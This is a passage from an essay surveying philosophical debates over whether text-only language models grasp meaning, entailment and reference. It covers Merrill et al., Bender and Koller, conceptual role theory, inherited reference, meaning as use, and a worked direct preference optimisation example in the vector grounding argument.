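Merrill and colleagues proved that this is always possible when the language is strongly transparent, meaning that an expression has the same value in every context where it is valid. Simple sums are an example. To represent "2+6", the learner goes through possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and queries whether each one equals "2+6". The first match is "8", so the learner stores the position of "8" in the list. It stores the same position for "3+5", and comparing the two stored numbers shows that the sums are equal.

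Most languages are not like this. The value of `x` depends on what the programmer assigned to it, just as "she" depends on whom people are talking about. For languages of this kind, Merrill and colleagues proved that emulation can be impossible. Their example is a family of languages made up of short programs like this one:

```python
def leq():
    return n < M
print(leq())
```

Each program replaces `n` with an ordinary number. `M` is a secret number, fixed within each language, and it may be infinite. The learner has to work out when `leq()` has the same value as `True`.

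Suppose the learner asks about programs in which `n` is 5, 80 and 1,000, and each time the answer is that they are equal. `M` could be infinite, in which case they are always equal, or it could be 1,001, in which case they differ once `n` reaches 1,001. The learner could ask about larger numbers, but a finite `M` just above the largest number it tried would always have given the same answers, so no finite number of questions can rule out a finite `M`.

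Merrill and colleagues took this as support for Bender and Koller, but the support is limited. To succeed, the learner must make no mistakes for any `n`. As Merrill and colleagues note, if `n` has a known maximum, the learner can find where the answers change by repeatedly halving the range. For numbers up to a million, that takes about 20 questions. Someone who could run these programs, but not look up `M`, would have the same problem as the text-only learner, because they would see only a finite number of outputs. The theorem therefore shows that finite evidence cannot settle a question about infinitely many cases, which is true for grounded learners too.

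The paper's proofs don't cover natural languages, though Merrill and colleagues expect the complexity of those languages to make the task harder. In their model, an expression's value depends only on the surrounding text, whereas the value of "the dog" in ordinary English also depends on which dog is around.

Even the positive result does not show that the learner acquires reference. It can discover that "2+6" and "3+5" are equal without learning what eight is. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that if an expression's meaning is the object it refers to in the world, an ungrounded system cannot have meaning in any direct sense. They were asking whether such a system could at least reproduce the relations between meanings.

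### Which sentences follow from which

A year later, Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) reached a more favourable conclusion about a different relation, entailment, in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*. A sentence x entails a sentence y if y is true in every possible situation where x is true. For example, "John has at least two cats" entails "John has at least one cat", but not the other way round.

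They began with an unrealistically simple speaker who picks at random from all the sentences they believe, or stops. If a body of text comes from such speakers, then

x entails y if and only if p(xy) = p(xx)

where p(xy) is the probability that a text begins with x followed by y. In other words, once someone has said x, they are just as likely to say y as to repeat x.

To see why, suppose speakers are equally likely to believe that John has zero, one, two or three cats, and have only two sentences to choose from.

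| Cats John has | What the speaker can do | Chance of each |
|---|---|---:|
| 0 | stop | 1 |
| 1 | say "at least one"; stop | 1/2 |
| 2 or 3 | say "at least one"; say "at least two"; stop | 1/3 |

Half of the speakers believe that John has two or three cats, and only they say "at least two". The probability that a text begins "at least two, at least one" is therefore 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/18. The probability that it begins "at least two, at least two" is also 1/18. Because the two probabilities are equal, "at least two" entails "at least one".

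In the other direction, "at least one, at least two" again has a probability of 1/18. But "at least one, at least one" can also come from speakers who think John has exactly one cat, which adds 1/4 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/16 and brings the total to 17/144, or about 12 per cent. That is more than twice 1/18, so "at least one" does not entail "at least two". Someone could work this out only by counting sentences, without knowing what any of them was about.

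Real speakers don't choose true sentences at random. The philosopher Paul Grice held that cooperative speakers try to be informative without saying more than they need to. Merrill and colleagues turned this into a formula for the probability that a speaker with beliefs w says y after saying x:

p(y | x, w) ∝ exp(α I(y | x; w) − c(y))

I is the information that y adds for a listener who has already heard x, c is the cost of saying y (its length, for instance), and α sets how much information matters. For such speakers, they proved a different test, in which $ marks the end of a text:

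x entails y if and only if p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$)

The right-hand side compares repeating y with stopping. Since repeating y adds no information, this ratio depends only on how much effort it takes to say y. The left-hand side compares saying y after x with stopping there. If x entails y, saying y adds no information either, so the ratios are equal. A later erratum qualifies the result, because the ratios can also match when y very nearly contradicts x.

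A model that perfectly predicted text by such speakers would therefore contain the information needed to tell which sentences follow from which. Merrill and colleagues also gave a more general argument that does not depend on Grice. As long as every two candidate meanings would give some text different probabilities, the probabilities determine which meaning is right. But the proof gives no method for finding the right meaning, and there may be no computable method.

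The entailment test depends on sentence probabilities that are hard to estimate accurately. Merrill and colleagues estimated that counting sentences would require about 10 billion of them to test entailment between four-word sentences, roughly the amount of text used to train GPT-3 in 2020, and about ten million times as much text for ten-word sentences. A language model can estimate the probability of sentences it has never seen, but the test also requires the probability of saying the same thing twice in a row. People seldom do that, so training does little to make a model's estimate of it accurate. In a simulation with three possible worlds and seven utterances, even a simple model based only on short runs of words distinguished entailed pairs from others better than chance.

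Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried the test on real models, from GPT-2 to Llama-2, using several collections of sentence pairs that people had labelled. On the broad collections, the models' probabilities distinguished entailed pairs from others better than chance, and models that were better at predicting text generally did better. According to the theory, speakers should avoid saying what they have already implied, so entailed sentences should score lower than others, but the models mostly scored them higher. The original test worked better for sentences that differed in "and" and "or".

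The likely reason is that people repeat themselves more than Grice's ideal speaker would. In samples of books, news, reviews and encyclopedia articles, between 0.24 and 1.88 per cent of sentences followed logically from the five before them. Merrill and colleagues estimated that an ideal speaker would produce at most about five such sentences in 100,000. Many of these sentences repeated a point for emphasis, and others were summaries, such as when a reviewer listed what was wrong with some oysters and then called them disappointing. The researchers found that allowing for inattentive listeners did not explain the reversal. Allowing for explanations that lead up to a conclusion might explain it, but they could not rule out that the models' probability estimates were wrong.

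These experiments show that models trained to predict text pick up information about entailment. The experiments don't confirm the theory of how that happens, because the researchers needed labelled examples to find out which result of the test indicated entailment.

The two later papers count against the strongest version of Bender and Koller's premise, that form carries no information about meaning. Bender and Koller did allow that models learn "some reflection of meaning", but if that includes which sentences entail which, it is much richer than their examples suggest. It still does not connect any word to the world. If "cat" had always meant dog and "dog" had always meant cat, and people had owned, noticed and discussed each animal exactly as they now do the other, the texts and every entailment between their sentences would be the same. Getting from entailment to reference requires a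 further argument, either that a word's role in reasoning fixes what it refers to or that models inherit reference from the people who wrote the text.

### Whether meaning requires intentions

Bender and Koller argue that the octopus fails because it cannot work out A's communicative intent. Other critics argue that a language model's output is meaningless because the model has no intentions of its own.

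Reynolds reports that Attah, in a 2025 article, rejected both premises of this second argument: that linguistic competence requires communicative intentions, and that language models lack them. Attah holds that the first premise rests on Grice's account of communication, which poorly describes how people use language. Without that account, Attah sees no good reason to deny that models have whatever intentions ordinary speakers have.

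*Reference without intentions in large language models* (Pepp, 2025) argues that we should not look to intentions to explain what a model's words refer to. *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?*, also by Pepp, distinguishes "subjectivist" meaning, which comes from the beliefs and intentions of whoever produces the words, from "consumerist" meaning, which comes from the language they are using. Human speech has both kinds, while a language model's output has only the consumerist kind, so it differs from human speech but is not meaningless.

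The distinction is plausible because a tourist who wants a hotel can read out the wrong line of a phrasebook and ask for a doctor. Her sentence is a request for a doctor in that language, whatever she intended.

The best reply in defence of requiring intentions is that the tourist still has a relevant one, because she intends to speak the language in the phrasebook. Without that intention, she would be more like the ant in an example Grindrod takes from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. The ant happens to trace the words "Nero played while Rome burned" as it crawls across a beach, but it has not said anything about Nero. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, defend this form of the requirement. They argue that words have literal meaning only if certain kinds of intentions lie behind them, that language models cannot plausibly have the right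 kinds, and that deferring to other speakers is no substitute.

The ant example shows that the shape of the words is not enough, but it doesn't show that intention is what is missing. The ant's track has no connection with English, whereas a language model's output depends on English throughout. If English speakers had used "Nero" differently, the model would too. Hattiangadi and Schoubye need to explain why that dependence is not enough for literal meaning, and the comparison with the ant doesn't explain it.

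Intentions more plausibly matter for what people do with words. Tiehen argues that asserting or promising something requires intending the listener to recognise what you are doing, and so requires an understanding of other minds. If so, a chatbot's "I will refund you" could mean what it normally means in English without being a promise. Tiehen argues that models lack this understanding because they cannot learn causal relations. This is a claim about their abilities, which experiments could overturn.

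Dropping the requirement for intentions would not defeat Bender and Koller's argument, because they also deny that the octopus has learned standing meaning. They could remove intent from their definition and still argue that nothing in the messages connects "coconut" with coconuts. Dropping the requirement would not answer Harnad either, because he would count consumerist meaning as parasitic.

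## 2022 to 2026: replies from conceptual role, inherited reference and use

Bender and Koller's argument did not settle the matter among specialists. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that about half of the natural language processing researchers surveyed in 2022 agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. Anyone who agrees needs an account of meaning that such a model could satisfy. Philosophers and cognitive scientists have looked for one in the relations between a system's concepts, the history of its words, and the norms that govern how people use those words.

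### Meaning as conceptual role

The octopus fails because it cannot connect "coconut" with coconuts. In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) reply that Bender and Koller assume that meaning depends on this connection but never show it. Many expressions mean something to us although they refer to nothing, such as "aphid-sized accordion" or even "perpetual motion machine", which describes something that could not exist. Two terms can also share a referent and differ in meaning. "Morning star" and "evening star" both name Venus, but people once used them without knowing they named the same planet.

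Their main example is the postage stamp. Most people picture a small piece of paper, but a country could make its stamps out of glass, or make them larger than a house for posting enormous packages. Nobody has considered everything that could be a stamp, so the word's meaning to us cannot be a list of those things. Roughly, a stamp is something you pay for and attach to a letter so that someone will deliver it. The concept depends on its links to payment, letters and delivery, and changes when those concepts change. Once credit cards existed, people knew without being told that they could use one to buy stamps.

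Philosophers call this view conceptual role theory: the meaning of a concept lies largely in how it relates to other concepts. Piantadosi and Hill borrow an example from the philosopher Ned Block, the equation f = ma. It relates force, mass and acceleration without quite defining any of them, and people can think with it even if they have no idea what force ultimately is. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as an optional part of a concept's role, which matters for some concepts and not for others. The octopus therefore lacks part of the meaning of "coconut", such as what a coconut looks like, but has other parts.

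Logic provides a case where roles seem to do all the work. In a technique called Church encoding, one system imitates another by containing things that interact in the same way. Suppose that TRUE and FALSE are procedures that each take two inputs and return one of them:

TRUE(a, b) = a

FALSE(a, b) = b

AND(p, q) = p(q, p)

Then AND(TRUE, FALSE) is TRUE(FALSE, TRUE), which returns its first input, FALSE. The other three combinations also give the correct results. Picking the first or second of two items has nothing to do with truth in itself, but the three procedures can serve as a small system of logic because of how they interact. Piantadosi and Hill suggest that training could adjust a neural network until its internal states interact in the way that human concepts do.

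The example also shows that relations alone don't settle which procedure is TRUE and which is FALSE. If you swap the labels, so that the procedure that returns its first input is called FALSE and the other TRUE, the third procedure behaves like OR. The procedures interact in the same way under both descriptions. Choosing between them requires a further fact, such as that people generally assert the sentences they count as true.

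Piantadosi and Hill treat whether a model can learn conceptual roles from text as an empirical question. They think it can, because people's concepts shaped what they wrote. They cite AlphaFold, a neural network that predicts the shapes of proteins. It had never been shown a zinc ion, but it often arranges a protein correctly around the place where one belongs. This shows that prediction can lead a network to structure absent from its training data, although a chemist still has to identify the missing ion as zinc.

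Floridi and colleagues object that Piantadosi and Hill conflate two questions. Language models obviously have systematic relations among their internal states, but it does not follow that those relations amount to the kind of meaning human concepts have. Human conceptual roles are grounded in sensory experience and shared practices. They write that models learn "shadows of meaningful human language use" from text.

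Piantadosi and Hill can accept that people's concepts have this background, since it is why they expect text to be informative. They can add that experience contributes one part of a concept's role, so a model without it has a poorer concept, not an empty one. But their examples show only that a particular word can do without a referent, not that a whole system could do without grounding. A person who understands "aphid-sized accordion" has seen small insects and probably an accordion. Like Harnad's "peekaboo-unicorn", the phrase is a new combination of words that the learner has already grounded.

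Piantadosi and Hill's argument about the senses has the same difficulty. They see no reason to think that a system with only one kind of input lives in a meaningless world, even if more senses would enrich that world. They compare this to the discovery that water is H₂O, which enriched a concept that already meant something. But the people who made that discovery could already drink water and wash in it. The comparison shows that an existing concept can grow, but leaves open whether a concept can start from text.

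Millière and Buckner list further problems. In Block's version of the theory, concepts mediate between sensory inputs and behaviour, and a text-only model has neither in any straightforward sense. Block also doubted whether a conceptual role is itself content or only helps to determine it. Another problem is holism. If every link contributes to a concept's meaning, then learning one new fact about the post changes what you mean by "stamp", and two people who know different facts never mean quite the same thing. Piantadosi and Hill treat this sensitivity as a strength, and heavy overlap between two people's concepts may be enough for practical purposes. But someone who accepts that answer can no longer say exactly when a model shares our concept of a stamp rather than merely having a similar one.

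Putnam's Twin Earth raises a more basic objection. Twin Earth is just like Earth except that the clear liquid in its rivers is a different chemical, XYZ. Before learning any chemistry, its inhabitants say all the same things about "water" that we once did and draw all the same inferences. But their word refers to XYZ and ours to H₂O. If Putnam is right, conceptual role does not fix reference, and a model that had learned every role perfectly would still need something else to connect "water" with one liquid rather than the other.

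### Inheriting a name

Putnam and Kripke argued that what a word refers to depends partly on its history. On Kripke's account, someone first names a thing, and the name then passes from speaker to speaker. Today's speakers refer to the thing because this chain of use leads back to it. Putnam added that speakers defer to experts. Many people cannot tell an elm from a beech, but when one of them points to an elm and says "This is a beech", the statement is false, because their word "beech" still refers to beeches.

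Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply this account to language models. They imagine Luke, who first learns of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano from a one-sentence article: "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." Luke texts you the same claim. It is false, because Kurt Gödel proved this, but it is still about Peano. Luke has never met Peano, and the only substantial thing he believes about him is true of Gödel instead. If reference depended on Luke's beliefs, his "Peano" would refer to Gödel. It refers to Peano because Luke picked up the name from people whose use of it goes back to Peano.

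Suppose a language model trains on the same article and produces the same sentence. Bender and Koller's premise was that the model receives only form. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that it receives forms with a history, and that this history can settle what the words refer to even if the model, like Luke, has no access to it. They claim that the octopus's words might refer to coconuts whether or not it could work out what "coconut" means.

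They don't claim to have proved that models' words refer. That depends on whether a model belongs, as Luke does, to a community that uses "Peano" to refer to Peano. They think that ordinary, fluent conversation is evidence of membership and that the usual arguments against membership are weak.

Mandelkern and Linzen test whether isolation from the world matters by imagining Izzy, who grows up from birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the outside is a screen that shows text and sends messages in response to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to write things like "Get me out of here!" and "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". They expect most people to agree that Izzy has joined our speech community and refers to Peano.

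Izzy is the closest example in this debate to a human being who learns from text alone, and the verdict about him is plausible. But we may be willing to credit him with reference partly because he has a human brain and body, can see the screen, and presumably wants to get out when he writes "Get me out of here!" None of these facts carries over to a model.

In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, Koch goes further than Mandelkern and Linzen, arguing that many expressions in models' output do refer, and to the same things as ours. He restricts the claim to semantic reference, which is what a word stands for in the language, and leaves aside speaker's reference, which is what someone means to pick out by using it. If a neighbour points at a wolfhound and calls it a deerhound, her word refers to deerhounds although she is referring to the wolfhound. Koch also assumes that models have no mental states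 like ours, reasoning that the case for reference can only get stronger if they do have them.

### Does borrowing a name require an intention?

Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, points out that on Kripke's account, someone who learns a name must intend to use it for whatever the person they heard it from used it for. Kripke did not think that causal contact with the name was enough. If you read about the mathematician Peano and name your cat after him, your use of "Peano" for the cat is causally connected to the mathematician, but it refers to the cat.

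Mandelkern and Linzen agree that some such intention may be necessary, but argue that it would have to be slight. Children use names successfully without thinking about speech communities, so at most a speaker needs an implicit tendency to conform to other people's use. They leave open whether a model could have such a tendency.

According to Millière and Buckner, Koch answers that a model's design serves the same purpose as the intention, which is to keep later uses of a word consistent with earlier ones. A language model is built to reproduce patterns in its training text, so its uses stay consistent without that intention.

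The published exchange over this answer concerns how to read Kripke's condition. *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, by Green, describes Koch as rejecting the view that speakers need an explicit intention to follow others' use, and as considering a weaker condition, that they must not intend to depart from it. Green thinks this is too weak. If someone who had been talking about Barack Obama told you she did not intend to refer to anybody, you would begin to doubt that she had been talking about him. Green prefers to require an intention but allows it to be implicit, as most of our intentions are when we walk or eat.

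Green then gives a different reason to think that models' words have their usual meanings. The philosopher J. L. Austin used the term "phatic act" for uttering words as words of a certain language, with sensitivity to its grammar. Green can say "Mbwa anabweka" as a Swahili sentence without knowing it means "the dog barks". He has still said something about dogs, and it may be true. Dust that settled into the shape of the same sentence would have no such meaning, because grammar had no influence on where it fell. Since language models are sensitive to grammar, Green concludes that they produce real words with real meanings. Koch (2025), in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, defends the Kripkean account against this alternative.

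Green's proposal has the advantage of covering words such as "all", "not" and "might", which don't name anything. But sensitivity to grammar cannot explain the connection between "mbwa" and dogs, since someone could follow Swahili grammar perfectly while using invented nouns. That connection still seems to come from the word's history, so his account needs something like Koch's.

An example in Lederman and Mahowald's *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) gives a clearer reason to doubt that reference always requires an intention. A page of a Shakespeare biography falls out of its binding into a faulty photocopier, which copies it by accident. "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to Shakespeare. Lederman and Mahowald call this derivative reference because it depends on the biographer's original use of the name. They reserve "basic" reference for words produced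 by something with beliefs, desires and intentions.

Language models do more than copy text, since they write sentences that nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald use simpler programs to explain how such sentences can have meaning. A program that draws single words at random from a library copies meaningful words, but if it happens to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence is an accident, and they do not count it as meaningful. A program that takes that sentence and replaces the name with another from its records might produce "Barack Obama was born in 1564". This sentence is new and false, but it means something because the program reliably preserves the structure of the original. Preserving grammar alone would not be enough, since "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical but makes no sense. They argue that a language model's new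 sentences are meaningful because the model reliably produces intelligible text as a result of training on intelligible text, and would produce gibberish if trained on gibberish.

This account explains an ordinary false sentence about Peano well, and it shows why the cat is a special case. You need an intention to make "Peano" stop referring to the mathematician, but it does not follow that you need one for the name to keep referring to him. Kripke's condition may describe how people keep a name's reference stable, and there may be other ways to do it.

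Ostertag also has an argument that does not depend on Kripke's wording. Mandelkern and Linzen suggest that "water" refers to H₂O because H₂O was present throughout the word's history. But oxygen was present wherever H₂O was, so the history cannot explain why "water" refers to H₂O and not to oxygen. Adding that we defer to chemists does not easily help, because chemists also use the word for impure samples and vary its meaning with the task.

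Ostertag is right that causal history alone does not fix what a word refers to. But his example concerns how "water" first came to refer to H₂O. If human speakers' intentions or abilities already settled that, a model could inherit the reference without establishing it again, as a photocopy does. His argument refutes the view that history alone explains reference, but not the more modest view that history can pass reference on.

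Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, accepts inherited reference but argues that a causal chain alone is not enough, since a model can distinguish Paris, France, from Paris, Texas. Both cities have a history of people calling them "Paris", and something must determine which history is relevant when the word appears in a given answer. Rhee proposes that expressions have "referential profiles", patterns of description, inference and correction that the model has absorbed in numerical form. This suggests that conceptual role and inherited reference are better combined. What the model says about the Eiffel Tower or about Texas selects one of the two histories, and that history connects the word to a city.

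### What words cannot inherit

The linguists Baggio and Murphy object in *On the referential capacity of language models* that the argument covers far fewer words than it seems to. Examples like "Peano" and "water" suit Kripke and Putnam, but it is much less clear what a history of "democracy" would lead back to. Words like "here", "now" and "us" depend on who is speaking, where and when, and Baggio and Murphy ask what place "here" could refer to when a model writes it.

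They are right about "here", because inheritance can supply the rule that the word picks out the speaker's location but not the location itself. In many conversations the user's situation or the text itself supplies one, as in "here is a list". When nothing does, the word picks out no place, although it still has its standing meaning in English.

Baggio and Murphy also reject the theory behind the argument. As internalists, they hold that the meaning of language depends on speakers' minds. In their view words never refer to anything; only people do, by using words together with their intentions and their models of the world. Marks made by ants and a text from Luke give a reader exactly the same data, and we treat them differently because we suspect that Luke meant something. Baggio and Murphy imagine a language model that is as fluent and accurate as ordinary ones but was trained only on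 ant trails that happen to spell out English sentences. They think it obvious that nothing philosophically important would follow from its success.

Mandelkern and Linzen can explain this last case by saying that the imaginary model's "Peano" refers to nobody because no ant trail has a history that leads back to Peano. An internalist has more trouble explaining why the two models should differ, since readers would respond to both models' sentences in the same way.

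Baggio and Murphy recognise that denying reference altogether creates a problem, because a chatbot's biography of Peano would then be true or false only under some reader's interpretation. They therefore suggest that a model's text can be about Peano or electrons even though the model cannot refer to them. This concession brings them close to Koch, who never claimed that models refer as speakers do. They still disagree about whether a text can be about Peano without a word that refers to him, but the answer does not affect how we should check a chatbot's biography.

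### A name for something new

Names with no history are the hardest case for inherited reference. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for that person and state facts about them without revealing who it was. The model wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but it is very unlikely that anyone in the training text had called him that.

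Their second example removes the historical figure too. A model draws a new picture out of typed characters, names its parts and uses those names to describe it. Neither the names nor the things they refer to existed before. Lederman and Mahowald assume that models can do this and ask what would follow. They did not test it systematically.

If models' words refer only derivatively, some human must have supplied the reference, and Lederman and Mahowald consider who that might be. They reject the people who rate answers in post-training, because they expect models without such training could also coin names. The developers might have intended the output to be meaningful, but if another team had built the same model only to measure the probability of sentences, it would be odd if its words meant nothing. The user might have intended the new name, "Marion Starlight", to refer to somebody, but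 if a random process had produced the same prompt, the name would still seem to refer to Robespierre. They find the reader the most promising candidate, although a reader can also make sense of marks the wind has left in sand.

They conclude that the simplest explanation may be that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. On a view called interpretationism, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if attributing them explains its behaviour well enough. Coined names are therefore evidence that models have intentions, at least for anyone who gives that view some credence. According to Millière and Buckner, Pepp proposes a basic capacity to have an object in mind that does not require full beliefs or intentions.

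Inheritance may explain more of these cases than Lederman and Mahowald allow. People often introduce a name through a description, as the police do when they give an unknown burglar a nickname. "Marion Starlight" appears among inherited words that pick out Robespierre, and part of a new picture can be described as "the tower on the left" before it gets a name. The new names could borrow their reference from these descriptions. Something inside the model must still tie each name to its description, so that the model keeps using the name for the same person or part in later answers. This could be an intention, but Lederman and Mahowald acknowledge that a simpler kind of representation might be enough.

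*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* defends meaningful output in another way. It denies that a model's use of names continues the human chains of reference, but maintains that the model's sentences can be true or false. If that is right, the case for meaningful output does not depend on membership of a speech community. Lederman and Mahowald's photocopier example supports the same conclusion, since a photocopier is clearly not a member of one.

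### Meaning as use

Gubelmann (2024) denies that language models face the symbol grounding problem. As Floridi and colleagues describe his view, meaning consists in the use of words within practices that have norms, an idea that goes back to Ludwig Wittgenstein. On this view, post-training brings models into some of these practices by rewarding them for using words properly, so their words have meaning and need no further link to the world.

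The idea that a word's meaning is its use is most attractive for words like "hello", which don't stand for anything. Someone who says "hello" when meeting people, and not when leaving them, knows all there is to know about its meaning. If every word were like this, a system that used words correctly would have nothing left to ground.

In *GPT on Gubelmann on Harnad on Symbol Grounding*, a published exchange with ChatGPT, Harnad replies that Gubelmann is discussing how well a tool works. He maintains that understanding requires the robotic abilities that T3 tests. He believes it also requires sentience, though he cannot explain why.

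This reply restates Harnad's theory and does not show what is wrong with Gubelmann's. But a defender of meaning as use has reason to take it seriously, because people do more with "apple" than write sentences containing it. They ask for apples, hand them over and complain when they get pears. If meaning is use, these activities are part of the meaning, and a text-only model takes part only in the talk. The reply has much less force for "hello" or "therefore", whose use is almost entirely talk. A defender of meaning as use should therefore judge the problem word by word instead of concluding that it never arises.

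Floridi and colleagues raise a different objection. They distinguish taking part in a practice from being used within it, as a traffic light is. Its red signal means "stop", and drivers can be fined for ignoring it, but the light does not tell anyone to stop and nobody blames it for a wrong signal. Floridi and colleagues hold that language models are like this. They rely on the philosopher Robert Brandom's view that making a claim involves taking on a commitment, so that others can ask for your reasons and hold you responsible if you are wrong. When a model gets a low reward in post-training, an optimisation procedure changes its parameters, but the model does not treat the reward as a reason to reconsider. When it writes that Paris is the capital of France, the person who uses the sentence is responsible for it.

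The distinction is sound, but it establishes less than Floridi and colleagues want. The red light does mean "stop", so a signal can have a public meaning just by being used within a practice. But the light lacks the standing to mean "stop" itself. If models are like traffic lights, Gubelmann is right that their output is meaningful, but he would be wrong to add that the models themselves mean it. He may not want to add that, since Koch reports that Gubelmann has also argued that models cannot yet perform speech acts.

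It is also less obvious that models are only like traffic lights. Post-training is poor evidence that a model responds to reasons, because it changes the system from outside. In conversation, however, a chatbot can give its grounds for a claim, consider an objection and withdraw the claim if the objection is good. That is part of what Brandom requires. Lasting commitment and accountability are harder to find, since a chatbot may repeat in the next conversation a claim it has just withdrawn, and it has little to lose by being wrong. Floridi and colleagues also require conscious agency, which would exclude models however well they kept their commitments. They need an argument that accountability requires consciousness, and the practice of giving reasons does not obviously provide one.

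### Which replies make models grounded

Only the inherited reference reply implies that a model's words are grounded. If Koch or Lederman and Mahowald are right, "Peano" in a chatbot's answer refers to Peano, and whether the sentence is true depends on what he did. According to conceptual role theory and the theory of meaning as use, a model's words can have meaning without this connection, although Piantadosi and Hill accept that adding it would make the meaning richer. None of the three replies implies that a model has the sensorimotor grounding that Harnad requires.

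Floridi and colleagues could accept most of the claims for inherited reference. They allow that one may call a model's outputs grounded, provided one adds that the model did not do the grounding, and they insist that "inheritance is not possession". The word "Shakespeare" on the photocopier's accidental copy would refer to Shakespeare even if nobody ever read it, so its reference does not depend on a present-day interpreter, but nothing inside the photocopier is about Shakespeare. Harnad asked how symbols could mean something to the system that handles them. A word's history can explain this only if training has also left something in the model that is about the same thing.

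## 2023 to 2026: the argument that training connects internal states to the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training gives a language model internal states that are about things in the world. Their paper on the vector grounding problem appeared as a preprint in April 2023 and in a journal in February 2026. Cojocariu, who rejects the argument, calls it the strongest available case that language models achieve referential grounding.

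### Information and selection

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that only referential grounding can end the regress in Harnad's dictionary, because the other four senses of grounding link one representation to another. An explanation that ends the regress has to start from things that have no meaning themselves, such as causes and effects. They find two conditions in teleosemantics, a family of theories that explain what a state represents by what it is for:

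- The information condition: the state carries information about something in the world, as smoke carries information about fire.
- The selection condition: evolution, learning or training kept the state because it carries that information.

Information alone is too common to count as meaning. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, as Cojocariu notes, but nobody thinks they have content. Information also provides no standard of correctness, because a tree ring has no function to fail at. Selection provides a standard by giving things functions. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because past hearts that did so kept animals alive, so a heart that stops is failing to perform its function.

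Edge detectors, which are cells in the visual cortex, meet both conditions. They become active when there is an edge in the scene, and evolution kept them because that information helped animals act appropriately. They can also be wrong. In the Kanizsa triangle, three notched discs make people see a bright triangle with edges that aren't on the page. Some of the cells respond anyway, and since their function is to signal edges, they misrepresent the page.

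The conditions are easy to meet. In a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's blog post, a reader named Wojciech Kryszak asks what separates a language model from an industrial controller, whose internal states also exist because engineers tuned them until the machine worked. On this theory, a controller might well represent temperature in a minimal way. This result is tolerable because Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that content requires understanding.

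A text-only model has no contact with edges or fires, so its information about them must come from what people wrote. Coelho Mollo and Millière compare this to how most of us know about enriched uranium. Most people have never been near any, but their thoughts are still about uranium because testimony links them to people who have, and the model is one more link in that chain. Coelho Mollo and Millière call such representations non-basic, because their content depends on other states that already have content, while an edge detector is a basic representation.

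Harnad would accept the uranium example as indirect grounding, but he requires a system to have some direct grounding of its own, whereas Coelho Mollo and Millière allow all the basic representations to belong to the people who wrote the text. Neither the uranium example nor Helen Keller's case can settle this disagreement, because no human reader depends on testimony alone. Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that a model's complete dependence on other people differs substantially from the biological case. But neither of their conditions requires the chain to begin inside the same system, so Harnad needs an independent reason for his requirement.

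### Training on preferences

The selection condition is harder to meet. Pre-training rewards a model for predicting tokens, and whether a prediction is correct depends on the text, not on uranium. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that predicting tokens may be a model's immediate function, while its ultimate function is something it achieves by predicting them, such as describing the world accurately.

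Their main evidence is post-training. Suppose that judges read pairs of answers and pick the one that contains more truths and fewer falsehoods. A method called direct preference optimisation then adjusts the model to reduce the following loss, where x is the question, y⁺ the answer the judges preferred and y⁻ the one they rejected:

L = −log σ( β [ log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) ] )

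Here π is the probability the model now gives an answer, and π₀ is the probability it gave before this training began. The function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how close the model must stay to its starting point. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one.

For example, someone asks for the capital of Australia, and the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.30, "Sydney" 0.60 and everything else 0.10. The judges prefer "Canberra". Before the first update π equals π₀, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. Let β be 0.5, and take one step of size 1 on the scores from which the model calculates these probabilities. The score for "Canberra" rises by β × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25, and the score for "Sydney" falls by the same amount. This multiplies their probabilities by e^0.25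 and e^−0.25 before the model rescales all three to add up to one:

- Canberra: 0.30 × 1.284 = 0.385, which becomes 0.404
- Sydney: 0.60 × 0.779 = 0.467, which becomes 0.491
- Everything else: 0.10, which becomes 0.105

The loss is now about 0.58. "Sydney" is still ahead, but a few more updates would reverse the order. In practice, training changes the weights that produce the scores, over many comparisons.

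Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that training on judges' preferences selects internal states because they carry information about the world. A state that carries information about Australia's capital helps the model give the answer that judges prefer, so training strengthens its influence. Whether that answer succeeds depends on which city is actually the capital. The model need not always be right, because a state can have the function of tracking the facts and sometimes fail at it, as when the model occasionally hallucinates.

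Grindrod objects that fine-tuning (also called post-training) is too marginal to make the difference between meaning and no meaning, because it isn't what makes language models impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that having content is separate from being impressive, which is fair, since an edge detector has content but isn't impressive.

The argument applies to fewer internal states than it first appears to. Training on judges' comparisons keeps the model close to its starting point, so many states remain only because no comparison affected them. If judges compared answers about Canberra but never about Ouagadougou, it is unclear why the model's information about Ouagadougou should have acquired a function. Coelho Mollo and Millière limit their claim to domains where the training emphasised accuracy. Post-training might instead strengthen a general tendency to use reliable information,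 which would cover both cities, but this would need experimental support.

### Truth, or what the judges believe

If the judges wrongly believe that Sydney is the capital, one update with the same numbers raises "Sydney" from 60 to about 70 per cent and lowers "Canberra" from 30 to about 21. The calculation is the same because the formula depends on the judges' preferences and includes no facts about Australia.

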